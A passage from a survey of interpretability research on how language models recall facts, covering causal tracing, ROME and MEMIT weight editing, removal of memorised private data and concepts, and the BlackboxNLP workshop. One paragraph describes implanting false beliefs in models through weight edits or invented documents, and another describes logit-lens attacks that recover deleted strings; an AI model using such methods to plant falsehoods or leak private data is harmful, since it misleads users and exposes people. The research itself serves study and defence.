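By this test, the feed-forward layers matter far more in every model, including those based on Qwen. Choe and colleagues suspect that information gets around a severed attention layer, so they trust the knockout more. But a knockout shows only that later layers need what attention supplies. Early attention could be preparing the subject's state for the feed-forward layers instead of storing facts.

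The difference between families is also inconsistent, since switching off early attention caused the clearer drop in Llama 3.2 3B, as it did in Qwen. The researchers found no simple cause for the Qwen pattern. It persisted when every subject was a single token, so it doesn't come from attention joining the pieces of a name. The size of the feed-forward layers, the number of attention heads and the vocabulary size didn't explain it either.

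Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process the subject. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. In one experiment, they froze the subject's state after a given layer by copying it into every later layer. On average, the model still answered correctly when they froze the state after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama, or layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

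GPT-2's attributes rate keeps rising well past this point. The models differ, but some of the information that accumulates in the subject's state may be unnecessary for the answer, just as probes can find properties that a model doesn't use.

Hochman and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of layers that was enough to produce the answer. This set averaged about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and it skipped at least one layer in between in 33% of Llama's cases and 79% of Qwen's. In about 80% of cases they found another set, usually deeper and longer, that also produced the answer. They don't know whether the models ever use these other sets without an intervention. The results still make it hard to say that a fact is stored in one particular layer.

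The subject's state could also hold its answers in a form that needs little further lookup. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), including a Technion researcher, proved in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way. Each subject's vector is a sum of its answers, one per relation, and the feed-forward layer selects the answer that fits the relation. For *N* subjects and *R* relations, the vector's number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to *R* · log *N*.

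Researchers trained small networks on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, vectors of 128 numbers were enough if training could adjust them, while fixed random vectors needed 512. They then froze a trained network, invented new facts and rewrote only the subjects' vectors to match. The feed-forward layer picked out many of the new answers without retraining, so it had learned to select answers, not just store a list of facts.

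In five pretrained language models, linear probes recovered answers from the subject's state best at roughly 50% to 80% of the model's depth, which is consistent with gradual enrichment. The researchers didn't intervene on these models, so they have shown the selection mechanism only in the small networks.

### Extraction by more than attention heads

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025), a Technion collaboration, found that some extraction happens at tokens before the last one. The paper traced how neurons in Llama 2 7B contributed to 889 answers, such as "Maria" for "Mozart's mother is". The state at "Mozart's" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", because a token can't attend to later ones. This state can contain both parents' names but can't favour the right one. Deeper attention and feed-forward layers at "mother" and at the last token then combine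 Mozart's features with the relation. Feed-forward layers therefore help both to enrich the subject and to choose the answer. Attention knockout could miss the part of this choice made before the last token if it only blocked the last token from attending to the subject.

The enriched state also depends on what comes before the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is "Real Madrid" for 2010 and "Juventus" for 2020. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the right answer became less likely when attention to the year was blocked from the subject in the early and middle layers, or from the last token from the middle layers on.

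When the researchers replaced the state at the end of the player's name with the state from the same prompt for another year, the scores shifted towards that year's club and away from the original one. The scores of his other clubs hardly changed. The year therefore affects the answer both through the player's name and directly at the last token, where upper feed-forward layers use it to favour one club over the others.

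### Two-step questions

This account implies that a model may have difficulty with questions that require two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon, then Yoko Ono. If early layers do most of the enrichment, the model may find Lennon too late for those layers to add information about him. Biran, Gottesman and others at Tel Aviv University tested this idea in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) with researchers from University College London and Google.

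They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed questions that it could answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", since a model might have learned those answers as shortcuts. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately.

To find out when each answer appeared, they used Patchscopes, which inserts a state into another prompt and has the model describe it. At "Imagine", they found Lennon in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right. At the last token, they found Ono in 71% to 86% of the cases that the model answered correctly. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared:

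| Model | Layers | Lennon at "Imagine", right final answer | Lennon at "Imagine", wrong final answer | Ono at the last token, right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

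The intermediate answer appeared before the final one in all six models. The evidence that failures come from a late intermediate answer is weaker. In four models, the intermediate answer appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in failed cases than in successful ones, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with back-patching. They saved a state from a later layer, put it back at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue, so the state passed through some layers a second time. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the models had answered incorrectly. The result supports the idea that the models had the needed knowledge, but in layers the calculation had already passed.

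The size of the effect is harder to judge, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some repairs could be due to chance. A user also cannot know in advance which pair to choose. The researchers present back-patching as a method of analysis, and expect that having a model write out its reasoning would work far better in practice.

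Yu and colleagues partly agree with this explanation. They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model answered 52.3% correctly, but for 42.4% it gave the intermediate person, here Mozart's mother. In these cases, the late layers added some support for the final answer but more for the intermediate one. The researchers therefore built an extra attention step that lets lower layers read states from higher ones. It improved the accuracy of four models on five sets of reasoning questions.

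A right answer to a two-step question can also come from a shortcut that filters like those of Biran and colleagues miss. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner, Geva and colleagues tested, for example, whether models could name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded any question whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training text, because a model could then link the two without finding the year.

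## Editing facts in a model's weights

If feed-forward layers supply a model's facts about a subject, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues tested this idea in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a year before Geva, Bastings and colleagues published their three-step account of recall. Meng's team, which included Belinkov and came from MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion, searched for the internal states that matter most when a model recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights that produce those states.

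### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures the indirect effect of each internal state, as the gender study did for neurons and attention heads. Instead of comparing two sentences, it compares a sentence with a damaged copy of itself. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle", the researchers run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they save every internal state.
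2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The model loses much of its information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but reset one state, at one token and one layer, to its saved value. The rest of the model computes as usual.

In an invented example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after the researchers restore one state. The total effect of the noise is 0.85, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.30. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer shows which states can recover the answer.

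The researchers did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. As expected, states at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward layer at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

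They then restored states at the subject's last token while holding the feed-forward outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring those from higher layers still had most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead did not produce this pattern. A clean early state therefore seems to help only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it.

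Meng and colleagues hypothesised that these layers recall facts about the subject, as the later three-step account also proposes. They conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

### A rank-one update

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer, the matrix *W* that turns the neurons' coefficients into the layer's output. Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate memory with its own key and value vectors, but in ROME the whole matrix is one memory. Its key *k* is the list of all the neurons' coefficients at the subject's last token, and its value is the layer's output, *Wk*.

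To get the key for "The Space Needle", the researchers average the coefficients over 50 short random texts placed before the name. To get a new value *v*, they search for an output that makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer, such as "Paris". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that it remains a landmark. Finally, they compute the new matrix:

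*W′* = *W* + *Λ* (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises which keys are common in ordinary text. The formula makes *W′k* exactly equal to *v* while disturbing the existing memories as little as possible.

For example, in a toy layer with two neurons, let *W* have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the key (1, 1) returns (1, 1), and let the new value be (3.5, 1). Let *C* have the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so ordinary text activates the first neuron much more than the second. Then *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.25, 1), its dot product with *k* is 1.25, and *Λ* is (2.5, 0) / 1.25, or (2, 0). The update has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), so *W′* has the rows (1.5, 2) and (0, 1). Multiplying *W′* by (1, 1) gives the new value, (3.5, 1).

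The common key (1, 0) now returns (1.5, 0) instead of (1, 0), a change of 0.5. The rare key (0, 1) returns (2, 1) instead of (0, 1), a change of 2. Without *C*, both would have changed by 1.25. The update is called "rank one" because each of its rows is a multiple of the same row, here (0.25, 1).

### Success, generalisation and specificity

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that each replace a true fact with a false one, and scored every edit in three ways. Success is the share of cases in which the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. Generalisation is the same share on rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer stays more probable. For an edit to a fact about the Space Needle, one such prompt might be about another landmark in Seattle.

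| Method, one edit at a time in GPT-2 XL | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a trained network that predicts weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |

Each competing method either failed to generalise the edit or applied the new answer to other subjects. After the edit "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", the model edited with ROME wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine and still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. The model edited with MEND described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

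The scores are lenient because they compare only two answers, so an edit can count as a success even if the model still prefers a third. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME with texts from models edited with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent. ROME also edits facts in only one direction. After an edit changes the Space Needle's city, the model may still give the old answer when asked about that city's landmark.

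### Thousands of edits at once

ROME's exact constraint covers one fact. In Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, a sequel that again included Belinkov, the researchers introduced MEMIT, which stores many facts together. It stacks the new keys in a matrix *K*, stacks the gaps between the desired and current outputs in a matrix *R*, and computes

change in *W* = *R* *K*ᵀ (*C* + *K* *K*ᵀ)⁻¹

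MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new memories. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new memory to fit exactly, while MEMIT balances its fit against that of the old ones. In the toy layer, MEMIT's formula returns about (2.39, 1) for the edited key instead of (3.5, 1), so the edit moves the output five ninths of the way to its target. In practice, a setting controls how much weight the old memories get.

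MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 supplies one sixth of the required change. MEMIT then recomputes the states, because editing layer 3 changes the input to later layers. Layer 4 supplies one fifth of the remaining change, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

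| Method, 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |

ROME's scores near 50% are at chance level, and its performance had already started to fall at 32 edits. The fine-tuned model scored well on edit success but could no longer write normal text. MEMIT kept GPT-J's fluency almost unchanged, though the edited model's specificity was ten points lower than the unedited model's. The 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours, but the researchers could have shortened this by running the separate searches in parallel.

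### Does tracing find the right place to edit?

The ROME researchers used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They edited GPT-2 XL at every layer and found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strong. They took this as confirmation that those layers store facts, but they had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), from Google Research and the University of North Carolina, tested whether tracing effects also match editing success for individual facts.

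They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, at each of several layers, they measured the fraction of the lost probability that tracing restored and how well ROME worked. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.81/0.9, or 0.9.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and editing works best there, the two measurements should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regressions to ask how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained:

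| Factors in the regression | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Tracing located many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

This result may partly be a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation across the other layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they used scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, other editing methods, or GPT-2 XL. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway, which is the task most like tracing.

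Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. This fits the ROME researchers' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it weakens the case for using tracing to find the layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues still say tracing shows that the subject's last token is important, and this is also the best token for ROME to target on average.

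In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accept the criticism of tracing but argue that another kind of localisation helps. They searched for the layers that retrieve a fact, rather than measuring effects on the output. Using a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained probes on the states at each layer and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers' feed-forward weights to change the sports that the models associated with the athletes, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

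Edits in these layers held up better under multiple-choice questions than edits at the places picked out by tracing. Retraining the model on half of the original facts also brought back less of the other half. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than edits made by training the whole model. So locating a fact can help make an edit last, if the method for locating it follows the steps the model uses to recall it.

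In causal tracing, a state that restores the answer "Seattle" carries enough information about the Space Needle for later layers to produce that answer. But the state after layer 15 also contains what earlier layers added, so its effect doesn't show that the weights of layer 15 hold the fact or that an edit must go there.

A successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case in which edits at random locations worked as well as training the full model. This weakens the ROME study's argument that its edits confirmed where facts are stored.

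### Consequences of an edit

A person who learns that Lionel Messi has moved to Inter Miami will also change their answer about which country he lives in. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, including Globerson and Geva, tested whether edited models do the same. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, includes 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. The recent facts are true, while the edits in the other two sets replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

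One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows four of the six kinds of test, with accuracy in GPT-2 averaged over the three sets of facts:

| Test | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Nicholas's sibling is Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling is now Nicholas's profession | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
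| Facts that lead to the subject | Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The other two tests check that the edit also works for "Prince Roger Nelson", and that the model still lists Tyka Nelson, Prince's real sister. Every method scored at least 86.8% on alternative names in every setting.

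These scores are low even though Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had worked on the original prompt and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66% across all the models they edited. The edited models did especially poorly on the logical consequences of edits to popular subjects. ROME scored 5.5% on these in GPT-J, compared with 53.8% for random facts, possibly because more facts depend on a popular subject.

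ROME's method may explain some of the failures. Its key is the state at the end of the subject's name, and "the founder of Paisley Park Records" does not contain the name "Prince". For the edit to take effect, the model would have to work out who the founder is before the edited layer, and the Tel Aviv research on two-step questions suggests that it often does so too late.

Cohen and colleagues compared these methods with one that leaves the weights unchanged. They put the new fact at the start of the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", and then asked the question. This method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, and 29 points higher in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. On the random facts, LLaMA scored 82.5% with the fact in the prompt and 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3, whose weights the researchers could not edit, scored between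 77.7% and 90.3% with this method.

In at least 68% of a sample of failures, the models produced a different wrong answer, unrelated text or a phrase such as "unknown" instead of repeating the old answer. With the fact in the prompt, LLaMA declined to answer in 71% of its failures, whereas ROME caused more wrong answers.

The scoring is weak because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere within 20 tokens. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) checked this kind of text matching by hand and found that it tends to accept wrong answers. They also found that the ranking of editing methods can change with the measure. RippleEdits' exact scores are therefore uncertain, although a 29-point gap is probably too large to come from text matching alone.

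### Removing private information

Deleting a fact differs from replacing it because the old answer must not be recoverable. In *REVS*, the Technion's Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) worked on deleting strings that models had memorised from their training text, such as real email addresses. They searched 15,000 sentences from the Pile, a large public text collection, and found 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama 3 8B could reproduce. They also trained the model to memorise 200 sentences with invented social security numbers.

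REVS uses vocabulary projection to find and change the weights that promote a string. An attacker needs the whole string, so the method targets only its two rarest tokens. For each one, it goes through these steps:

1. Project each feed-forward layer's output onto the vocabulary, and pick the layers where the token ranks high.
2. In those layers, take the neurons that the prompt activates most, and among them choose the ones whose value vectors rank the token highest.
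3. Project each chosen value vector onto the vocabulary, lower the token's score, and convert the scores back into a vector with the pseudo-inverse of the output word matrix.
4. Repeat until the token's rank in the layer's output is low enough.

Success depends on each token's rank in the model's predictions. A token in 40th place scores 0.4, and one outside the top 100 scores 1. The string gets the higher score of its two tokens, since hiding one is enough to protect the string. Specificity is the share of other memorised strings that the model still reproduces, which shows how far the edit damages similar material. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these measures, and for the social security numbers it also includes results on new prompts.

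| Llama 3 8B | Method | Strings hidden | Other strings kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | REVS | 98.9 | 82.2 | 89.6 |
| Social security numbers | Limited fine-tuning | 63.9 | 24.3 | 37.0 |
| Email addresses | REVS | 59.7 | 65.7 | 62.4 |
| Email addresses | Limited fine-tuning | 53.0 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| Email addresses | MEMIT, adapted for removal | 63.6 | 24.8 | 35.4 |
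| Web addresses | REVS | 78.2 | 30.9 | 44.3 |
| Web addresses | Limited fine-tuning | 59.1 | 18.6 | 28.0 |

REVS had the best combined score on all three datasets. Results were much weaker for strings the model had memorised naturally than for the invented numbers, and removing some web addresses made the model lose more than two thirds of the others. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but removing the social security numbers lowered accuracy on maths problems from 47.8% to 44.2%.

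Ashuach and colleagues tested whether the strings were gone by looking for them inside the model. One attack applied the logit lens to every layer and collected the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens. Another collected the tokens whose scores changed most from one layer to the next. The third repeated the first after adding random characters to the prompt. A string counted as leaked if any layer revealed it. REVS resisted these attacks best in every case except email addresses in Llama 3 8B, where it came a close second.

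All three attacks use vocabulary projection, which REVS also uses to hide the tokens, so they could miss information that survives in another form. The researchers leave tests with probes to future work. A successor from the group, *CRISP* (2025), uses sparse autoencoders to remove whole concepts.

### Erasing a concept

Geva's group at Tel Aviv, with colleagues at New York University and Oxford, also moved from editing single facts to erasing whole concepts. Making a model forget Harry Potter with ROME or MEMIT would require listing and editing every fact about him. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that instead removes the concept from the feed-forward value vectors. PISCES starts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of feed-forward layers. Each output is a weighted sum of value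 vectors, so the researchers can apply the same autoencoder to the value vectors.

They project every feature onto the vocabulary, keep those whose top or bottom words concern the concept, and check the selection by hand. They then find the value vectors that activate these features most strongly, set the features to negative values, and rebuild the vectors. They leave the other vectors alone because each reconstruction introduces a small error.

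The researchers erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, they asked the model 50 questions about it and others about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, and gave it a general knowledge test. To test whether the knowledge could return, they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, after removing any passage that contained an answer to the test questions, and asked the questions again. A model that had lost the answers should not regain them from this text.

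The results below are percentages of each unedited model's score. ELM and RMU are two fine-tuning methods for making a model forget.

| Model and method | Concept, after erasure | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Concept, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
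| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

On Llama, RMU and PISCES perform almost identically before retraining, but retraining restores nearly all the knowledge for RMU and about two thirds for PISCES. Testing with questions alone would not have revealed this difference. PISCES therefore removes more than the other methods, but "erasure" is too strong a word, since much of the knowledge was still recoverable.

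PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having a clear feature for the concept. The method worked well for golf and baseball and poorly for uranium. It edits only feed-forward layers, although attention heads may also store facts. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) proposes editing the model's embeddings to make erasure more robust.

### Many edits in a row

MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch, but new facts arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that editing GPT-J one fact at a time, with either ROME or MEMIT, gradually damaged the model's knowledge of other facts. The model lost about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

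Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that the problem persists in a newer model, Llama 3 8B. MEMIT and its successor AlphaEdit, which limits how much existing knowledge changes and protects earlier edits, both failed by 2,000 successive edits. Edit success and the model's general language ability both fell sharply. The same number of edits in one batch did little harm, and batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

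Liu and colleagues trace the failure to weights that drift further from the original with each edit. They prove upper limits on the size of the weights. These limits rise in proportion to the number of edits for methods like MEMIT, and with the logarithm of that number for methods like AlphaEdit. Their own method keeps a running total of all the keys so far. After each edit, it produces the same weights as a single batch of all the edits would, and the limit stops growing. In practice, rounding errors can build up and make the weights differ from the batch result.

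Other explanations and remedies have also been proposed. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to edits that distort the main directions of the weight matrices, and filters out the parts of each edit that do this. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that methods with a normalisation step stayed stable over 20,000 edits, and collapsed immediately without it. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to choose a few neurons for each edit, and reports that models kept their general knowledge and maths scores after 3,000 edits.

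### Editing in practice

Standard tests probably make editing look more useful than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that many tests give the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it writes and stop it at the correct length, neither of which happens when a user asks a question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compares edited models' answers to questions and to their negated forms, which should differ, and concludes that most of the apparent success comes from shortcuts.

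Putting new facts in the prompt also remains a strong alternative when there are many facts to update. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) introduced a benchmark of large numbers of real factual updates and compared ROME, MEMIT and two other editors with retrieval, which looks up relevant facts in an outside store and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval did far better in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it needed more computation for each answer. The case for changing weights is stronger when the goal is to remove private data, because adding text to the prompt leaves the data in the model.

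Some researchers teach a model a false claim in detail to study how the model handles it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares two ways to do this, AlphaEdit and fine-tuning on invented articles and textbooks that repeat the claim. AlphaEdit needs the claim broken into single-sentence facts, whereas the invented documents can describe it in full. These research uses don't show how often companies edit the models they sell. ROME was intended as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not for large-scale use.

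## BlackboxNLP, tutorials and shared benchmarks

Researchers in this field often cannot compare results because each group uses its own prompts and its own measure of success. For example, Hanna et al. and Haklay et al. both scored circuits for faithfulness but defined it differently, even though Belinkov co-authored both studies. Since 2019, he and his students have helped run a yearly workshop, teach the methods and build a common benchmark.

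### The BlackboxNLP workshop

BlackboxNLP is a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks that process language. Tal Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi started it in 2018. According to BlackboxNLP's *The Ninth Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2026), it has met alongside EMNLP every year except 2019, when it met alongside ACL. These are the field's two largest conferences. Belinkov co-edited the 2019 proceedings before he moved to Haifa. He joined the Technion faculty in October 2020, so the November 2020 edition was the first with a Technion organiser. He and Dana Arad, a Technion doctoral student, were among the seven organisers in 2025 and the eight in 2026.

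The workshop published intervention studies from the start. The 2018 programme included Zhang and Bowman's probes of random networks and an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues pushed a model's state towards the right verb form. In 2020 Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts presented an early version of the interchange intervention, which swaps internal states between two inputs to test whether a network follows a proposed procedure. A 2024 paper by Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy helped establish attribution patching.

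The list of topics has changed too. BlackboxNLP (2025) listed mechanistic interpretability, which it describes as reverse engineering, first and probing for linguistic properties fourth. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) doesn't use the word "probing", though it still invites tests of whether information "can be decoded from internal representations". It also adds a topic on checking whether analysis methods are valid.

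The 2025 edition, in Suzhou, China, received 99 submissions. The organisers accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three papers from teams in a shared task. Several of the full papers study only what models write, such as their biases when they judge other models' answers. Others, described in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers*, take up problems that the Israeli groups had worked on:

- *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* suggests that an edit may do more collateral damage when its subject is linked to many other facts. Cohen and colleagues had also had trouble with edits to popular subjects.
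- *PrivacyScalpel* uses a sparse autoencoder to suppress private information, as REVS does with vocabulary projection. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, after further training on a company's emails, it cut the leakage of email addresses from 5.15% to zero and kept over 99.4% of the models' usefulness.
- *The Lookahead Limitation* argues that models add numbers by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, a model that writes the hundreds digit first has to know whether the tens will carry. The tens add up to 9, so the answer depends on the units, which are two digits away, and this is the kind of sum on which the models fail.

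Belinkov is an author of only two papers in the proceedings, and both concern the shared task.

### Tutorials and tools

In 2020 Belinkov taught a tutorial at ACL, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, with Sebastian Gehrmann and Ellie Pavlick. It covered probing classifiers, tests of model behaviour on specially built sentences, and interactive visualisation, along with the shortcomings of each. Interventions were not yet one of its main subjects, although Gehrmann and Belinkov published their mediation study of gender bias that year.

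They got much more attention in a 2024 tutorial on transformers at EACL, the European counterpart of ACL. Its teachers included Hosein Mohebbi, who also organises BlackboxNLP, and Michael Hanna, who had worked with Belinkov on circuits. The tutorial covered methods that measure how much each token draws on the others, and causal methods that isolate the part of a model responsible for a task. The earlier course was mostly about what a model's states contain, while much of this one was about how the model computes its answer.

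Software has made the newer methods easier to learn. At the 2025 workshop, Hanna and three colleagues presented *Circuit-Tracer*, a free library that finds circuits made of learned features, draws them and lets the user intervene on them. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Some researchers want results that people outside the field can use. The first Actionable Interpretability Workshop took place at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. Haklay, one of Belinkov's doctoral students, announced it as an effort to bridge "the gap between insights and actions". BlackboxNLP's 2026 call also includes turning findings about models into practical solutions as a topic.

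### What counts as "mechanistic"

Much of this work now goes by the name "mechanistic interpretability", and researchers disagree about what the name covers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who had both helped to organise BlackboxNLP in 2022, distinguished four meanings in *Mechanistic?* (2024):

| Meaning | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that makes a causal claim about how a model computes its output |
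| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by a particular community, which grew up separately from NLP research |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research |

The 2020 gender bias study counts as mechanistic interpretability under the narrow technical meaning of the term, but an ordinary probing study does not. Both count under the broad technical meaning. Neither counts under the narrow cultural meaning, because their authors belonged to the older NLP community. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a split between the NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities, which developed in parallel, and explain why many NLP researchers still adopted the newer term for their own work.

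The two communities were already less separate than their names suggest. Neel Nanda and Conmy, both well-known members of the newer one, published at BlackboxNLP, Nanda in 2023 and Conmy in 2024. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov presented *Have Faith in Faithfulness* at ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. That workshop met again in 2026, so the communities still hold separate meetings even though they share authors and methods.

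*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) cites Saphra and Wiegreffe among those who argue that causal analysis and localisation set mechanistic work apart. Wiegreffe is also a co-author of *MIB*, which adopts something close to the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic" but applies it to the evidence rather than the method. One of the methods it tests, information flow routes, involves no intervention and adds a connection to a circuit when the vectors at its two ends are similar. The researchers then judge the resulting circuit by intervening on the model. This seems a sensible way to settle the practical side of the dispute, because any method, including a probe, can propose a mechanism that an experiment can then test.

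### The MIB benchmark

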